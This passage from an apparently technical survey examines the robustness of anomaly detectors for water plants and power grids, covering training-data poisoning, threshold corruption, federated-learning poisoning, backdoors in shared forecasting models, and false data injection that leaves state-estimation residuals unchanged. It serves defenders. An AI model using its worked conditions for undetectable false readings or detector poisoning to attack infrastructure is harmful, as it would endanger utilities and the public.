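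The drift example shows how this works. The mean residual has moved to 2 and the threshold is still 3, so the detector raises 457 alarms a day. The engineer discards the readings that raised alarms, computes the mean and standard deviation of the rest, and sets a new threshold three standard deviations above the new mean:

| Retraining | Mean of kept readings | Standard deviation | New threshold | Alarms per day |
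|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | – | – | 3.00 | 457 |
| Once | 1.71 | 0.79 | 4.09 | 52 |
| Twice | 1.95 | 0.95 | 4.81 | 7 |
| Three times | 1.99 | 0.99 | 4.96 | 4 |

The first retraining doesn't fully solve the problem, because the discarded readings are the ones that best show how far the sensor has drifted. After three rounds the detector has adapted. The calculation would be the same if false data had caused the shift, and the detector would then have learned to treat the false data as normal.

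Selection by alarms does keep out extreme records. How far the remaining bad ones move the detector depends on how many there are and how unusual they are. Take a simple detector that accepts readings close to the average of its training data. If a fraction f of the records lie at a distance d from the true average, all on the same side, they move the learned average by

shift = f × d

If 5% of the records are at 2.5 standard deviations, for example, the average moves by 0.125 standard deviations. This is a small shift for one retraining, but the next round starts from the new average.

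*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) analyses anomaly detectors that learn from a fixed number of recent points. The limits it places on the attacker can include the share of the data the attacker controls and the number of false alarms the attack may cause. Operators can estimate that share from who has access to which sensors and archives. They can also train on a longer stretch of data, so that a given number of bad records makes up a smaller share, but the detector will then adapt more slowly to real drift.

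An autoencoder has no such simple formula. Training reduces its error on all the records it receives, including the bad ones, so its residuals tend to be smaller for similar readings later.

Finally, the engineer sets the alarm threshold, which contamination can distort even if the model is sound. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the engineer uses 10,000 records to set the threshold and accepts a false-alarm rate of 1%. The threshold then goes just below the 100 highest scores. If 50 of these come from an unnoticed attack, only 50 normal records remain above the threshold, so it is too high. If there are 150 attack records and they all score higher than the normal ones, the threshold falls among the attack records and 50 of them no longer raise an alarm.

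A threshold set this way starts to accept the attack once the share of bad records exceeds the false-alarm budget. A stricter budget therefore makes the threshold easier to corrupt. At 0.1%, eleven bad records in 10,000 would be enough. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* cites an attack in which researchers poisoned the regression that a related method uses to learn its alarm threshold. The paper's own false-alarm guarantee assumes that no attacks occur during calibration, which the paper acknowledges an operator can't verify.

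### Measured effects of contaminated training data

*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* compared eleven detectors on SWaT after contaminating their training data. The researchers removed seven channels that never changed, which left 44. They then contaminated the normal training data in three ways:

- adding randomly chosen attack readings and treating them as normal;
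- adding the attack readings closest to the average normal reading;
- adding random noise to some of the normal readings.

They changed or added readings equal in number to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training data, and repeated each test with three random seeds. The table gives each detector's F1 score after clean training and its largest fall under any of the twelve combinations.

| Detector | What it judges a reading by | Clean F1 | Largest fall |
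|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in reconstructing 30 time steps | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | How crowded the nearby training data are | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detector | Angles to nearby training readings | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing one time step | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest training reading | 0.848 | 0.648 |
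| One-class support vector machine | A boundary around the training data | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| Principal component analysis | Fit to the main linear patterns | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Histogram score | How common each channel's value is | 0.771 | 0.007 |
| Cluster-based outlier factor | Distance to clusters of readings | 0.754 | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | How quickly random splits isolate it | 0.733 | 0.000 |
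| Minimum covariance determinant | Distance from a robust average | 0.726 | 0.126 |

The five detectors with the best clean scores also had the largest drops. Random attack readings did the most damage overall, and 1% contamination with them cut the nearest-neighbour score from 0.848 to about 0.335 and the LSTM autoencoder's from 0.881 to about 0.440. For a detector trained on the full set of normal readings, 1% is about 2,800 readings, or 46 minutes of data at one reading per second.

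A few attack records in the training data can affect the nearest-neighbour detector because it measures the distance from a new reading to the fifth-nearest one in that data. Once the data contains five similar attack readings, that distance is small for every later reading of the same kind, however many normal records there are. Principal component analysis finds patterns across the whole dataset, and 1% of the records usually changes those patterns only slightly.

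Part of this effect may come from how the data were split. For every detector except the LSTM autoencoder, the researchers divided the readings at random, so an attack reading in the training data could have been recorded within seconds of one in the test data. A detector would almost certainly recognise such a close match. The results therefore probably overstate the damage for a new attack that differs from the contaminated records, and are more relevant to an attack or fault that happens again.

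Attack readings close to the normal average mostly did less harm in small numbers, but at 10% they severely affected several of the detectors that rely on nearby readings. Noise made little difference, but the researchers tested only one noise level, and random noise is much less systematic than a sensor that always reads too high.

The isolation forest's score did not fall when its training data was contaminated, but even with clean training data it missed 42% of the attack readings, compared with 31% for principal component analysis and 20% for the LSTM autoencoder. Subtracting each detector's largest fall from its clean score puts principal component analysis first, at about 0.77, and leaves the LSTM autoencoder at 0.44. Principal component analysis, the simpler of these two models, may therefore be the better choice for an operator who can't vouch for the training data.

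This ranking comes from one testbed, and the researchers tuned some detectors much more thoroughly than others. They also set every threshold on clean, labelled data that included attacks, and few plants have such data. The study therefore measures damage to the model but not to the threshold. Results could be worse in a plant where the same bad records affect both.

### Frozen or updated models

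A model that is never retrained can't learn from false data that arrive after its deployment, although its original training data may already have been contaminated. But it becomes less accurate as the system changes, and it produces more false alarms. If operators raise its alarm threshold to stop them, an attacker can manipulate the data more without being detected.

*When Normality Shifts* (2026) describes a dilemma in updating detectors for tabular data. Without adaptation, a detector fails when normal data change, but if it adapts to everything it receives, it also learns from the anomalies.

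Mao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough*, tested how much better ways of picking out the normal readings could help. They compared three versions of the same autoencoder. The first stayed frozen. The second kept updating on readings with low anomaly scores, as a real system might. The third updated only on readings that the benchmark labels as normal, which is impossible in a plant because nobody has the labels in advance.

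The comparison covered 180 settings, one for each combination of nine dataset groups, four ways of running the updates and five random seeds. Performance was measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well a detector ranks anomalies above normal readings. A gain of more than half a percentage point over the frozen model counted as clear.

| Result compared with the frozen model | Settings |
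|---|---|
| Both kinds of update gave a clear gain | 27 |
| Only updates on labelled normal data gave a clear gain | 63 |
| Neither gave a clear gain | 90 |

The realistic updates gave a clear gain in only 15% of settings. Better selection could have helped in another 35%, but in the remaining half, even perfect labels were not enough. The updates reduced the reconstruction error every time, but this improves detection only if errors on normal readings fall relative to those on anomalies, which often didn't happen.

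Updating the detectors with labelled normal data improved the score on SWaT by 7 to 15 percentage points, and on the water-quality dataset GECCO by 12 to 58. On Daphnet, which contains movement data from people with Parkinson's disease, it lowered the score by almost 9 points on average. The potential gain for water systems is therefore large, provided the operator can find clean data. The experiments included no poisoning attacks, so they don't show how much harm updating would do under attack.

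The evidence on deliberate poisoning is mixed. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) found that an autoencoder retrained during operation resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks in SWaT, and suggested that such detectors may be more robust to poisoning than image classifiers. Later that year, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) showed that poisoning through retraining could succeed on real industrial data. The earlier result is therefore better read as a failure of particular attack methods than as proof that these detectors are safe.

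*Unsupervised Online Detection of Pipe Blockages and Leakages in Water Distribution Networks* (2025) distinguishes passive methods, which learn continuously, from active ones, which detect a change in the data before adapting. Passive methods can follow a slow false shift without anyone noticing, whereas active methods at least signal that something has changed, though they must still identify what it is.

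*Online Detection of Water Contamination Under Concept Drift* (Li, Malialis and colleagues, 2025) describes an active system for chlorine sensors in water networks that uses two thresholds to separate contamination from drift. It outperformed the other methods tested on two realistic networks. The system treats a constant offset in a sensor as drift, which is sensible for an ageing sensor, but an offset added by an intruder could look the same in the data. Telling them apart would require other evidence, such as a maintenance record or a laboratory sample.

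Most plants are probably safer with a model that stays frozen between reviewed updates. Unattended updates rarely gave a clear gain in Mao and colleagues' experiments, so an operator loses little by waiting for a review. The reviewer can check whether a recalibration, a new recipe or the season explains the change in the data, and run the old and new models on the same recent data. If the old model raises an alarm and the new one does not, someone should find out why before the new model goes into service.

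## Mixed units, signal types and equipment

A plant's channels would be harder to compare than the pixels of a picture even if its normal data never changed. Every pixel is a brightness on the same scale, recorded at the same moment. One row of plant data may contain a temperature in degrees, a tank level in millimetres, a pump that is on or off, and a chlorine value from a sample taken that morning. Another plant will have different channels.

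### Signals within one plant

Sampling rates vary widely across infrastructure. *Characterizing Cross-Relay Generalization Failure in Machine Learning-Based Power System Protection* (Nadayil Kizhakkethil, Oelhaf and colleagues, 2026) simulates protection relays, which disconnect faulty power lines. The relays record voltage and current 9,600 times a second. BATADAL, a benchmark based on a simulated city water network, has one row of data per hour.

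A model usually needs values for all its channels at the same times, so engineers resample the data. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) kept one row every five seconds from the SWaT and WADI datasets. A two-second disturbance can fall between two rows and be missing from the resampled data.

They filled short gaps in WADI with a straight line between the readings on either side. This works in an archive, but a live detector doesn't have the later reading yet and has to use something else, such as the last known value. Its input then contains patterns that weren't in the training data. Filling gaps this way also spreads errors. If nine readings are missing and the next one is wrong by 10 units, the filled values are wrong by 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9 units.

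Stale values are harder to notice than missing ones, because a sensor that has stopped updating looks like a steady process. In *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?*, Wen and Chen (2026) added ten kinds of artificial fault to electricity data from 12 building meters. Missing values were trivial to find, but every model did poorly on readings that stuck at one value. Engineers can record the time since each channel's last real update and give it to the model as an extra input.

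### One budget for three channels

To put channels on a common scale, engineers often standardise them. They subtract a channel's mean m from each reading x and divide by its standard deviation s:

z = (x − m) / s

A perturbation budget of 0.1 in standardised units therefore allows a change of 0.1 × s in the original units. The table shows this change for three channels, using illustrative numbers.

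| Channel | Standard deviation | Change allowed by a budget of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.5 degrees | 0.05 degrees |
| Tank level | 80 mm | 8 mm |
| Valve (0 = closed, 1 = open) | 0.3 | None, since 0.03 of a step is impossible |

The valve in this example is open 90% of the time, so its standard deviation is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. Changing its recorded state from open to closed moves the value by 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3 standardised units. A budget that allows this also allows changes of 1.7 degrees in temperature and 267 mm in level. For a valve that is open 99% of the time, the same change is about 10 units.

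The budget is also uneven for the two continuous channels. The standard deviation measures how much the process varied in the record, which has little to do with the sensor's accuracy. Suppose the temperature sensor is accurate to 0.2 degrees and the level sensor to 2 mm. A change of 0.05 degrees is too small to distinguish from the temperature sensor's error, while a change of 8 mm is four times the level sensor's error.

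The size of the allowed change also depends on which records are used to calculate the standard deviation. In the earlier two-product example, the flow stays near 20 or 60 units. If the plant makes each product half the time, the standard deviation across both products is at least 20 units, so a budget of 0.1 standard deviations allows a change of at least 2 units. Within one product, the standard deviation may be only 1 unit, in which case the same budget allows a change of 0.1 units.

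Scaling by the variance, the square of the standard deviation, is worse because the limit then depends on the unit of measurement. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines its limit on each change as a constant times the variance of the input. Applied literally to the tank level, a constant of 0.1 would allow a change of 640 mm if the data are in millimetres, but only 0.64 mm if they are in metres. The standard deviation doesn't have this problem, because it changes with the unit in the same way as the readings.

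### A budget for mixed channels

A usable budget for plant data needs at least three kinds of limit:

- for each continuous channel i, a maximum change cᵢ in its own unit, so that |δᵢ| ≤ cᵢ;
- for each discrete channel, a list of permitted states, so that the altered value is always one of them;
- for the attack as a whole, a total cost B, so that the sum of the weights wᵢ of all altered channels is at most B.

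A continuous channel may also need limits on its range and on how fast it can change. These limits have to be separate for each channel. In the simulated chemical plant used in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026), the numerical rate limits differ by a factor of 5,201. Nijsse and colleagues simulated an attacker who adjusted continuous readings, without range limits, to satisfy rules about flows and tank levels while leaving all on/off states fixed. In one case, this produced a flow meter reading of −62 cubic metres per hour, which a lower limit of zero would have excluded.

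Discrete channels also change how engineers search for the worst case, because the gradient methods used on images rely on small steps, which are impossible for a valve recorded only as open or closed. Ten on/off channels have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of states. If the attacker can change at most two channels, only 56 combinations remain, including the original. Engineers can test all 56, optimising the continuous readings separately for each. The number of combinations grows quickly if states can also change at different times within the window.

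The weights describe how hard each channel is to reach. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) proposes such weights for tabular data, assigning a cost to changing each feature and giving the attacker a total budget. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (2023) extends the idea to categorical features, with a cost for each change from one value to another.

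Suppose an engineer gives a temperature sensor in an outdoor cabinet a weight of 1, a level sensor in a locked building a weight of 3, and a valve state stored in a controller a weight of 6. An attacker with a budget of 4 can alter the temperature and the level but not the valve state. A budget of 6 is enough for the valve state alone, and altering all three separately requires a budget of 10. But if all three values pass through a server with a weight of 8, an attacker with a budget of 8 can alter all three there. The weights should therefore apply to points of access, as should counts of compromised channels.

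The defender has to estimate both the costs and the attacker's budget, as the 2022 paper acknowledges. These estimates may be poor, which is another reason to report a curve over several budgets instead of a single score.

### Moving a model to another site

Image researchers can share datasets and pretrained models because a model can process any photograph once it is resized. Plant data are less interchangeable. A model built for SWaT's 51 channels can't process WADI's 127, and the seventh channel may be a pressure in one plant and a pump state in another. Engineers at each site choose their own tags, the names that identify channels. Control logic also differs, so starting a pump at a tank level of 40% may be normal in one plant and a fault in another.

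*Transfer Learning for Security* (Li, Kundu and colleagues, 2024) reports that most methods for adapting models to a new domain had been tested on images, and that simply fine-tuning an existing model doesn't work when the new dataset has different features from the one it was trained on.

Even when two locations have the same channels, a model trained at one may not work well at the other. Nadayil Kizhakkethil and colleagues trained a small neural network to detect faults from the voltages and currents at one relay, then tested it on seven others in the same simulated grid. They repeated this for each of the eight relays. On average, the models raised false alarms in 8.8% of fault-free stretches of data at the relay used for training and in 34.1% at other relays. Models trained at the middle of the three substations did worst, with false alarms in 67% of fault-free data at the other two.

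The F1 score barely changed, from 0.730 to 0.734, because the models also missed fewer faults at the new relays. Faults were present in 68% of the simulated data but are rare on a real grid, where the extra false alarms would matter far more than they do in this score. The result may overstate the problem for better detectors, since even at its own relay the average model missed 40% of the fault data. The researchers also trained and tested the models on unscaled measurements, and scaling them separately at each relay might have removed part of the difference.

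Adaptation can help models transfer between plants. In *Medoid Prototype Alignment for Cross-Plant Unknown Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, Wang (2026) matched typical examples from a gas system and a water storage system, and reached an average F1 score of 0.838 in four transfer tests. Transfer worked better in one direction than in the other. *Balancing Performance and Fairness in Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports smaller performance losses between clusters of power plants. A model trained on one cluster had an average F1 score of 0.989 across the clusters, although another cluster appeared to need its own tuning. Similar equipment could explain why these models transferred more easily.

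Differences between sites give plants some protection. An intruder who has worked out which false readings fool the detector at one water works can't simply reuse them at another with different tanks, sensors and set points. But the operator has to collect normal data, train a model, set its threshold and test it at every site. A utility with 40 pumping stations may have to maintain 40 detectors, while an intruder only has to learn the station under attack. Sharing models between sites would reduce the operator's work, but it would also make attacks easier to reuse.

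### Pretrained time-series models

A time-series foundation model is a large model trained on data from many fields so that it can forecast a new series without further training. This is attractive for a plant with little data of its own, but results so far are mixed.

Wen and Chen compared foundation models with small models trained for each task. On simulated jet-engine data, the foundation model MOMENT ranked high-risk periods above normal ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.731, compared with 0.957 for a small autoencoder. MOMENT also did worse than a simple detector on pump sounds. But Google's foundation model TimesFM had the lowest error in forecasting electricity use on the 12 building meters. Extra training on the target data might have improved the foundation models, but none of them received it.

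Uray, Messineo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*, tested TimesFM on SWaT. Their best version had an F1 score of 0.480, against 0.833 for principal component analysis. The forecast error rose sharply when an anomaly began or ended, but was close to zero in between. TimesFM forecast from the latest 100 readings, so once all 100 came from an anomaly, it forecast more of the same.

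Anand, Nguyen and Pappas (2026) had more success with TimesFM as a second detector in *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models*. In a simulated power grid with 34 measurements, TimesFM detected false data in every trial, while a detector based on the grid's equations raised no alarm. One likely reason is that their system stops adding readings to the model's history during an alarm, so the model can't adapt to the false data. The attack also lasted only one second of simulated time.

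If a plant changed to a legitimate new operating mode, this rule would keep the history frozen, and the alarm could continue until someone reset it. A shift slow enough to avoid an alarm would still enter the history.

Foundation models are exposed in a different way, because anyone can download TimesFM, for example, and study it offline. Zhang and colleagues tested six foundation models and found that small changes to the input could reverse a forecast's trend, shift it or change its size. The most recent readings tended to be the most vulnerable. An attacker would still need some of the plant's data, but not a copy of a private model.

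In their main experiments, Anand and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know about the second detector. They also ran a test in which the attacker could query that detector and tried to evade both. The error the attacker caused in the system's estimated state fell from 0.637 to 0.007. This is encouraging, but the test covered one sensor and ten trials, with only 20 rounds of refinement for each attack.

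If a supplier trains a shared model on a poisoned dataset, every customer may also receive the same backdoor. *TimeGuard* (2026) studies defences against backdoors in forecasting models. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025) notes that most defences for language models filter harmful text, which doesn't help when a language model forecasts energy use from numbers.

### Training together without pooling data

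In federated learning, several sites train a joint model without sharing their records. A server sends each site the current model, the site trains it on local data, and the server combines the resulting changes. In the simplest version, with equal weight for each of n sites, the server adds the average change to the old parameters:

new parameters = old parameters + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

The sites first have to agree on the channels. A model that reads ten time steps at once has 510 inputs at a site with 51 channels and 1,270 at a site with 127, so the server can't average the first layers of the two models.

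Federated learning keeps each site's operating data private, but it lets a compromised site influence the detector at every other site. The server can look for unusual updates, but this works best when honest updates resemble one another. Nijsse and colleagues argue that updates from different plants will not, because the plants differ in equipment, set points and daily cycles. A poisoned update can therefore fall within the range of honest ones.

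The test used ten simulated sites, three of them compromised. The attackers labelled recordings of particular attacks as normal. With simple averaging, the share of these attack readings that the detector caught fell by 11.7 percentage points in the main experiment. The overall F1 score barely changed, so an operator who checked only that score would have missed the damage.

In a smaller comparison, taking the median of the updates instead of the average still lost 4.2 to 6.2 points when attackers poisoned the data. FLTrust, which compares each update with one trained on the server's own clean data, lost 1.4 to 2.0 points, but someone must supply clean data that represent all the sites.

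Nijsse and colleagues propose that each site should also prove that its training data obey known physical rules. Combined with five ways of merging updates, this check removed 78% of the damage (95% confidence interval 57% to 97%). A cryptographic version lets a site prove compliance without revealing its readings, but it checks only 32 of 1,024 rows. It also doesn't prove that the site trained on those data, so a dishonest site could submit a clean batch for checking and train on another.

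All ten sites in the experiment were parts of one plant's record. The results are therefore most relevant to a utility with several plants of the same design, and they don't measure how well federated learning works when sites have different equipment.

### Hardware and deadlines

Controllers and relays often stay in service for ten years or more, and their processors may have little capacity for anything beyond their original task. Wen and Chen's small autoencoder is 13.8 kilobytes, while MOMENT is 138 megabytes, about ten thousand times as large.

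Some models are too slow for some systems, even on modern hardware. In the relay simulation, a new window of data is ready every 5 milliseconds. On a high-end graphics card, the small autoencoder took 0.29 milliseconds per call and MOMENT took 13.4, so MOMENT would fall behind. Both would be fast enough for the resampled SWaT data, which has one row every five seconds. The measured times exclude data preparation, and an old controller would be slower.

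Some defences can add to the delay because they run a model on several slightly altered copies of its input and compare the outputs. On the graphics card, the small autoencoder processed 16 inputs at once as quickly as one, but MOMENT took 50 milliseconds for 16 inputs and 13 for one. A processor that runs the copies one after another would need 5.9 milliseconds for 20 copies, even if it ran the autoencoder as fast as the graphics card did, and that is too long for the relay.

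The cryptographic proof takes 12 seconds and 3.8 gigabytes of memory on a modern desktop-class processor. This is acceptable once per training round on a separate computer, but not for checking each reading on a controller. A large detector can likewise run on a server that receives a copy of the data, where it can warn operators about slow changes but can't stop a command that takes effect within milliseconds.

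Attackers also face deadlines. Li, Yang and colleagues (2020) assume in *ConAML* that an intruder can read and change only the compromised sensors and must finish each change within one sampling period. A process sampled every few seconds gives both the intruder and the defender far more time to compute than a relay does.

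## How physical laws limit false sensor data

An intruder who produces false readings in time still has to make them agree with the other sensors. For example, if more water enters a tank than leaves it, the level should rise. Engineers already compare measurements to find faulty meters, and the same comparisons limit which false readings an attacker can use without being detected. But some false readings satisfy every known relation between the measurements, so checks based on those relations can't detect them.

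### The feasible set as a list of conditions

Let x be the true readings at one moment and δ the changes an attacker makes to them. The altered readings x + δ belong to the feasible set if they meet all of these conditions:

- δᵢ = 0 for every channel i that the attacker can't reach;
- lᵢ ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every channel, where lᵢ and uᵢ are the lowest and highest values it can report;
- A(x + δ) = b, where each row of the matrix A describes an exact relation, such as flow in equals flow out;
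- G(x + δ) ≤ h, where each row of G describes a one-sided relation, such as a branch pipe carrying no more than the main pipe;
- the attacker can compute and insert the changes within one sampling period.

The true readings already satisfy Ax = b. Subtracting this from the third condition leaves Aδ = 0, so the changes must cancel out in every relation. Li and colleagues prove this in *ConAML* and give the example of three current meters at a junction, where the first reading must equal the sum of the other two.

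Suppose the three meters read 100, 60 and 40 amperes. If an attacker can alter only the second meter, any change means the first reading no longer equals the sum of the other two. An attacker who can alter the second and third can shift 5 amperes between them, so that they read 65 and 35. An attacker who can alter all three can choose any values for the second and third and set the first to their sum. In general, an attacker who can alter r channels that are subject to k independent relations has r − k independent choices.

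These relations limit the direction of a change but not its size. If δ satisfies Aδ = 0, so does 100 × δ, and only the channel limits cap the size of the change. A norm budget limits the size and allows any direction, so it can permit small changes that contradict the other sensors and forbid large ones that agree with them.

An attacker can send readings that violate a physical relation between measurements. The relation limits the attacker only if software or an operator compares the readings. Because measurements are noisy, the comparison needs a tolerance, and the attacker can falsify readings within that tolerance.

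### A tank with a false level reading

Consider a tank with an area of 10 square metres, an inflow of 36 cubic metres an hour and an outflow of 30 (all numbers for this tank are illustrative). It gains 6 cubic metres an hour, or 0.1 a minute, so the level rises by 0.01 metres a minute. The three measurements have to satisfy a balance:

area × change in level = (inflow − outflow) × time

If the level reading stays flat, it is wrong by 0.30 metres after 30 minutes. The flat value is normal for this tank, so a limit alarm on the level alone wouldn't go off. A balance check compares the change in the level reading with the change calculated from the flow meters. The difference grows by 10 mm a minute, so a check with a tolerance of 15 mm detects the error after 1.5 minutes.

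Other combinations of false readings do balance:

| Level reading | Inflow reading | Outflow reading | Does it balance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 10 mm a minute (true) | 36 (true) | 30 (true) | Yes |
| Flat | 36 (true) | 30 (true) | No |
| Flat | 30 | 30 (true) | Yes |
| Flat | 36 (true) | 36 | Yes |
| Flat | 33 | 33 | Yes |
| Rises 10 mm a minute (true) | 40 | 34 | Yes |

An attacker therefore needs to control at least two of the three channels. An attacker who controls all three can choose only two values independently, because the three readings must satisfy one relation.

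If the operator adds a second level sensor that the intruder can't alter, the level reading has to be right to within the tolerance, which rules out every row with a flat level. The last row remains possible because adding the same amount to both flows doesn't affect the level. Protecting the inflow meter as well would rule out that row, because the true level and inflow determine the outflow.

If only the inflow meter is protected, an attacker can still report a flat level by faking an outflow reading of 36. The operator therefore has to decide which error would do the most harm. To prevent an overflow, the operator should protect the level sensor first. The protected sensor also needs a route to the software that does not pass through the first sensor's controller.

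The second level sensor has another advantage over the balance check, in which flow meter errors add up over time. If the inflow meter reads 1% too high, the implied level rises 0.6 mm a minute too fast, and the check raises a false alarm after 25 minutes. Engineers can avoid this by restarting the comparison every ten minutes, when the meter error has contributed only 6 mm. But a false level that drifts by 0.8 mm a minute then adds at most 8 mm in each comparison, which is too little to trigger an alarm. After ten hours, the reading is wrong by 0.48 metres. Comparing two level sensors doesn't involve the flow meters, so it needs no restarts and would reveal this drift.

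### False data in a power grid

A grid has far more measurements than a tank, but the mathematics is similar. Control centres use state estimation to calculate conditions across the grid from meter readings. In the simplified linear version, known as the DC model, the unknown state consists of voltage angles at the buses, the points where lines meet. The readings z depend on the state s through a matrix H, which describes how the grid's lines connect and how easily each carries power:

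z = Hs + e

Here e stands for the measurement errors. There are m readings and n unknown angles, with m usually much larger than n. Software finds the estimate ŝ that best fits the readings, giving more weight to accurate meters:

ŝ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

The matrix W contains the weights. The software then calculates the residual z − Hŝ and raises an alarm if its L2 norm exceeds a threshold.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that this check has a blind spot. Suppose false data a are added to the readings, and a = Hc for some list of angle errors c. The new estimate is

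(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = ŝ + c

and the new residual is

z + Hc − H(ŝ + c) = z − Hŝ

The estimated angles are wrong by c, but the residual is unchanged, however large c is. The false readings correspond to a grid state that could exist, so they agree with one another.

One example is a grid with three buses and three lines. The angle at the third bus is fixed at zero, and in suitable units each line's flow equals the difference between the angles at its ends. If the other two angles are 5 and 2, the three flow meters read 5, 2 and 3.

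| Meter readings | Estimated angles | Size of residual |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 3 (true) | 5, 2 | 0 |
| 8, 2, 3 | 7, 3 | 1.73 |
| 8, 2, 6 | 8, 2 | 0 |

Changing one reading produces a residual. Changing two readings consistently produces none, and the software accepts a first angle of 8 instead of 5.

Liu and colleagues also proved that an attacker who can alter any m − n + 1 meters can always find undetectable false data. In the example, this is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 meters. With fewer meters, whether the attacker can find such data depends on which meters they can alter.

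The proof can help defenders choose which meters to protect. False data must leave the readings of protected meters unchanged, so engineers can check whether any nonzero c makes Hc zero in the rows for those meters. If none does, an attacker cannot create undetectable false data of this kind. To rule out such data, the operator must protect at least n meters in suitable places. The largest grid that Liu and colleagues tested has 299 unknown angles and 1,122 meters, so its operator would have to protect at least 299 meters, or about 27%.

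### How many meters an attacker needs

An operator who can't protect that many meters needs to know where the grid is weakest. Liu and colleagues measured this on five standard test grids with 9 to 300 buses. The table shows their results for the 300-bus grid.

| Aim of the false data | Choice of meters | Meters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any error at all | Free | 4 |
| An error in one chosen angle and no others | Free | 10 or fewer for most angles, under 40 for all |
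| Errors in ten chosen angles | Free | 55 to 140 |
| Any error at all | Random | About 340 for a 60% chance |

In all five grids, an attacker could introduce some error into the estimate by falsifying just four meters. The voltage angle at a bus affects only the meters at that bus, at neighbouring buses and on the lines between them. For a bus with a single line, that means four meters, which measure the power entering the grid and the flow along the line at each end. Protecting any one of them would stop an attacker from changing that angle alone, although an attacker with access to more meters might combine the change with others.

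The difference between 4 and 340 depends only on which meters the attacker can reach. A report that 80% of the meters are secure is therefore weak evidence that the system is secure, because the four meters an attacker needs may be among the other 20%. The difficulty of an attack also depends on the attacker's aim. In another test, an attacker with 700 randomly chosen meters who wanted to change one angle without disturbing any others could do so for only 13 to 16 of the 299 angles.

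These results assume that the attacker knows H, but Liu, Ning and Reiter note in a longer journal version with the same title (2011) that a grid's configuration changes often because of maintenance and unexpected outages, and that normally only control centres have the current version. They add that many meters are in guarded substations and that experienced operators might notice something odd.

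An attacker whose knowledge of the grid is outdated can be detected. Suppose that in the three-bus example, the line between the first two buses now carries half as much power for the same difference in angle. An attacker who still adds 3 to the first and third readings leaves a residual of about 1.2 instead of zero. Whether this raises an alarm depends on the threshold. The 2011 paper also analyzes false data that don't fit H exactly but stay within the errors the software tolerates. An attacker without an exact solution may therefore still cause some error.

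The DC model is an approximation that becomes less accurate in large grids. False data that fit it exactly may not fit the full nonlinear equations, so the meter counts are more accurate for the linear check than for a real control centre.

### Consistent false data against learned detectors

Since the residual check can't detect data of the form a = Hc, researchers have trained neural networks to recognise them using other patterns. Li and colleagues tested whether such a network still works when the attacker also tries to fool it.

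In the researchers' main threat model, the attacker knows only the compromised sensors' readings and uses a substitute for the defender's model. They also assume the attacker knows the physical relations among the compromised sensors, because anyone could work out many of these relations by watching the sensors for long enough.

The attacker uses gradients to search for false data, as with images, but applies them only to channels that can vary freely, then calculates the remaining channels from the physical relations between them. If the attacker doesn't know some sensors' readings, they look for a change that works for many plausible values of those readings.

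The first experiment simulated a grid with 39 buses and 46 flow meters. The defender's network classified 98.3% of records correctly, half of which contained false data of the form a = Hc. The second used 25 sensors from SWaT. The attacker altered some of its seven flow meters, and the false readings had to respect three relations:

- one flow could not exceed another;
- two meters had to agree within a small tolerance;
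- the sum of two flows had to match the sum of two others, again within a tolerance.

The researchers checked these relations against the normal data and confirmed them with the testbed's managers. The defender's network was 97.2% accurate. The table shows the share of false records the network detected when the attacker tried to evade it.

| System and altered meters | Full knowledge, no relations | Full knowledge, relations obeyed | Limited knowledge, relations obeyed |
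|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 10 | 0% | 0% | 14.4% |
| Grid, 13 | 0% | 0% | 4.3% |
| Grid, 15 | 0% | 0% | 28.1% |
| Water, 2 | 0% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Water, 5 | 0% | 0% | 2.3% |
| Water, 7 | 0% | 2% | 1.1% |

Requiring the attacker to obey the physical relations barely improved detection, but it did reduce how much false data the attacker could inject into the water system. There, the changes made with limited knowledge were about a tenth as large, by L2 norm, as the unconstrained attacker's. In the grid, they were about half as large with 10 or 13 meters, but slightly larger with 15.

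The grid in this experiment was easy to attack because it had few meters for each unknown. With 39 buses, it has 38 unknown angles and 46 meters. By Liu and colleagues' rule, an attacker who controls any 46 − 38 + 1 = 9 meters can inject undetectable false data, and the attacker controlled at least 10 in every test. Real grids may have more meters for each unknown, as the 300-bus test grid does.

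A larger weakness of the water experiment is that the "anomalies" used to train the detector were normal readings with random noise added, not the attacks recorded on the testbed. The results therefore show that attackers could disguise noise, but not that they could disguise a disturbance of the process. The relations also compared flows only at a single moment. A balance between flows and tank levels over time would have restricted the attacker further.

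Tests need to include the physical relations between readings. Testing only the neural network would have overstated the danger of an earlier method, which used an autoencoder to make false readings resemble normal ones. In the grid, this method fooled the neural network every time, but more than 90% of its examples broke the grid's equations, so the ordinary residual check would have removed them.

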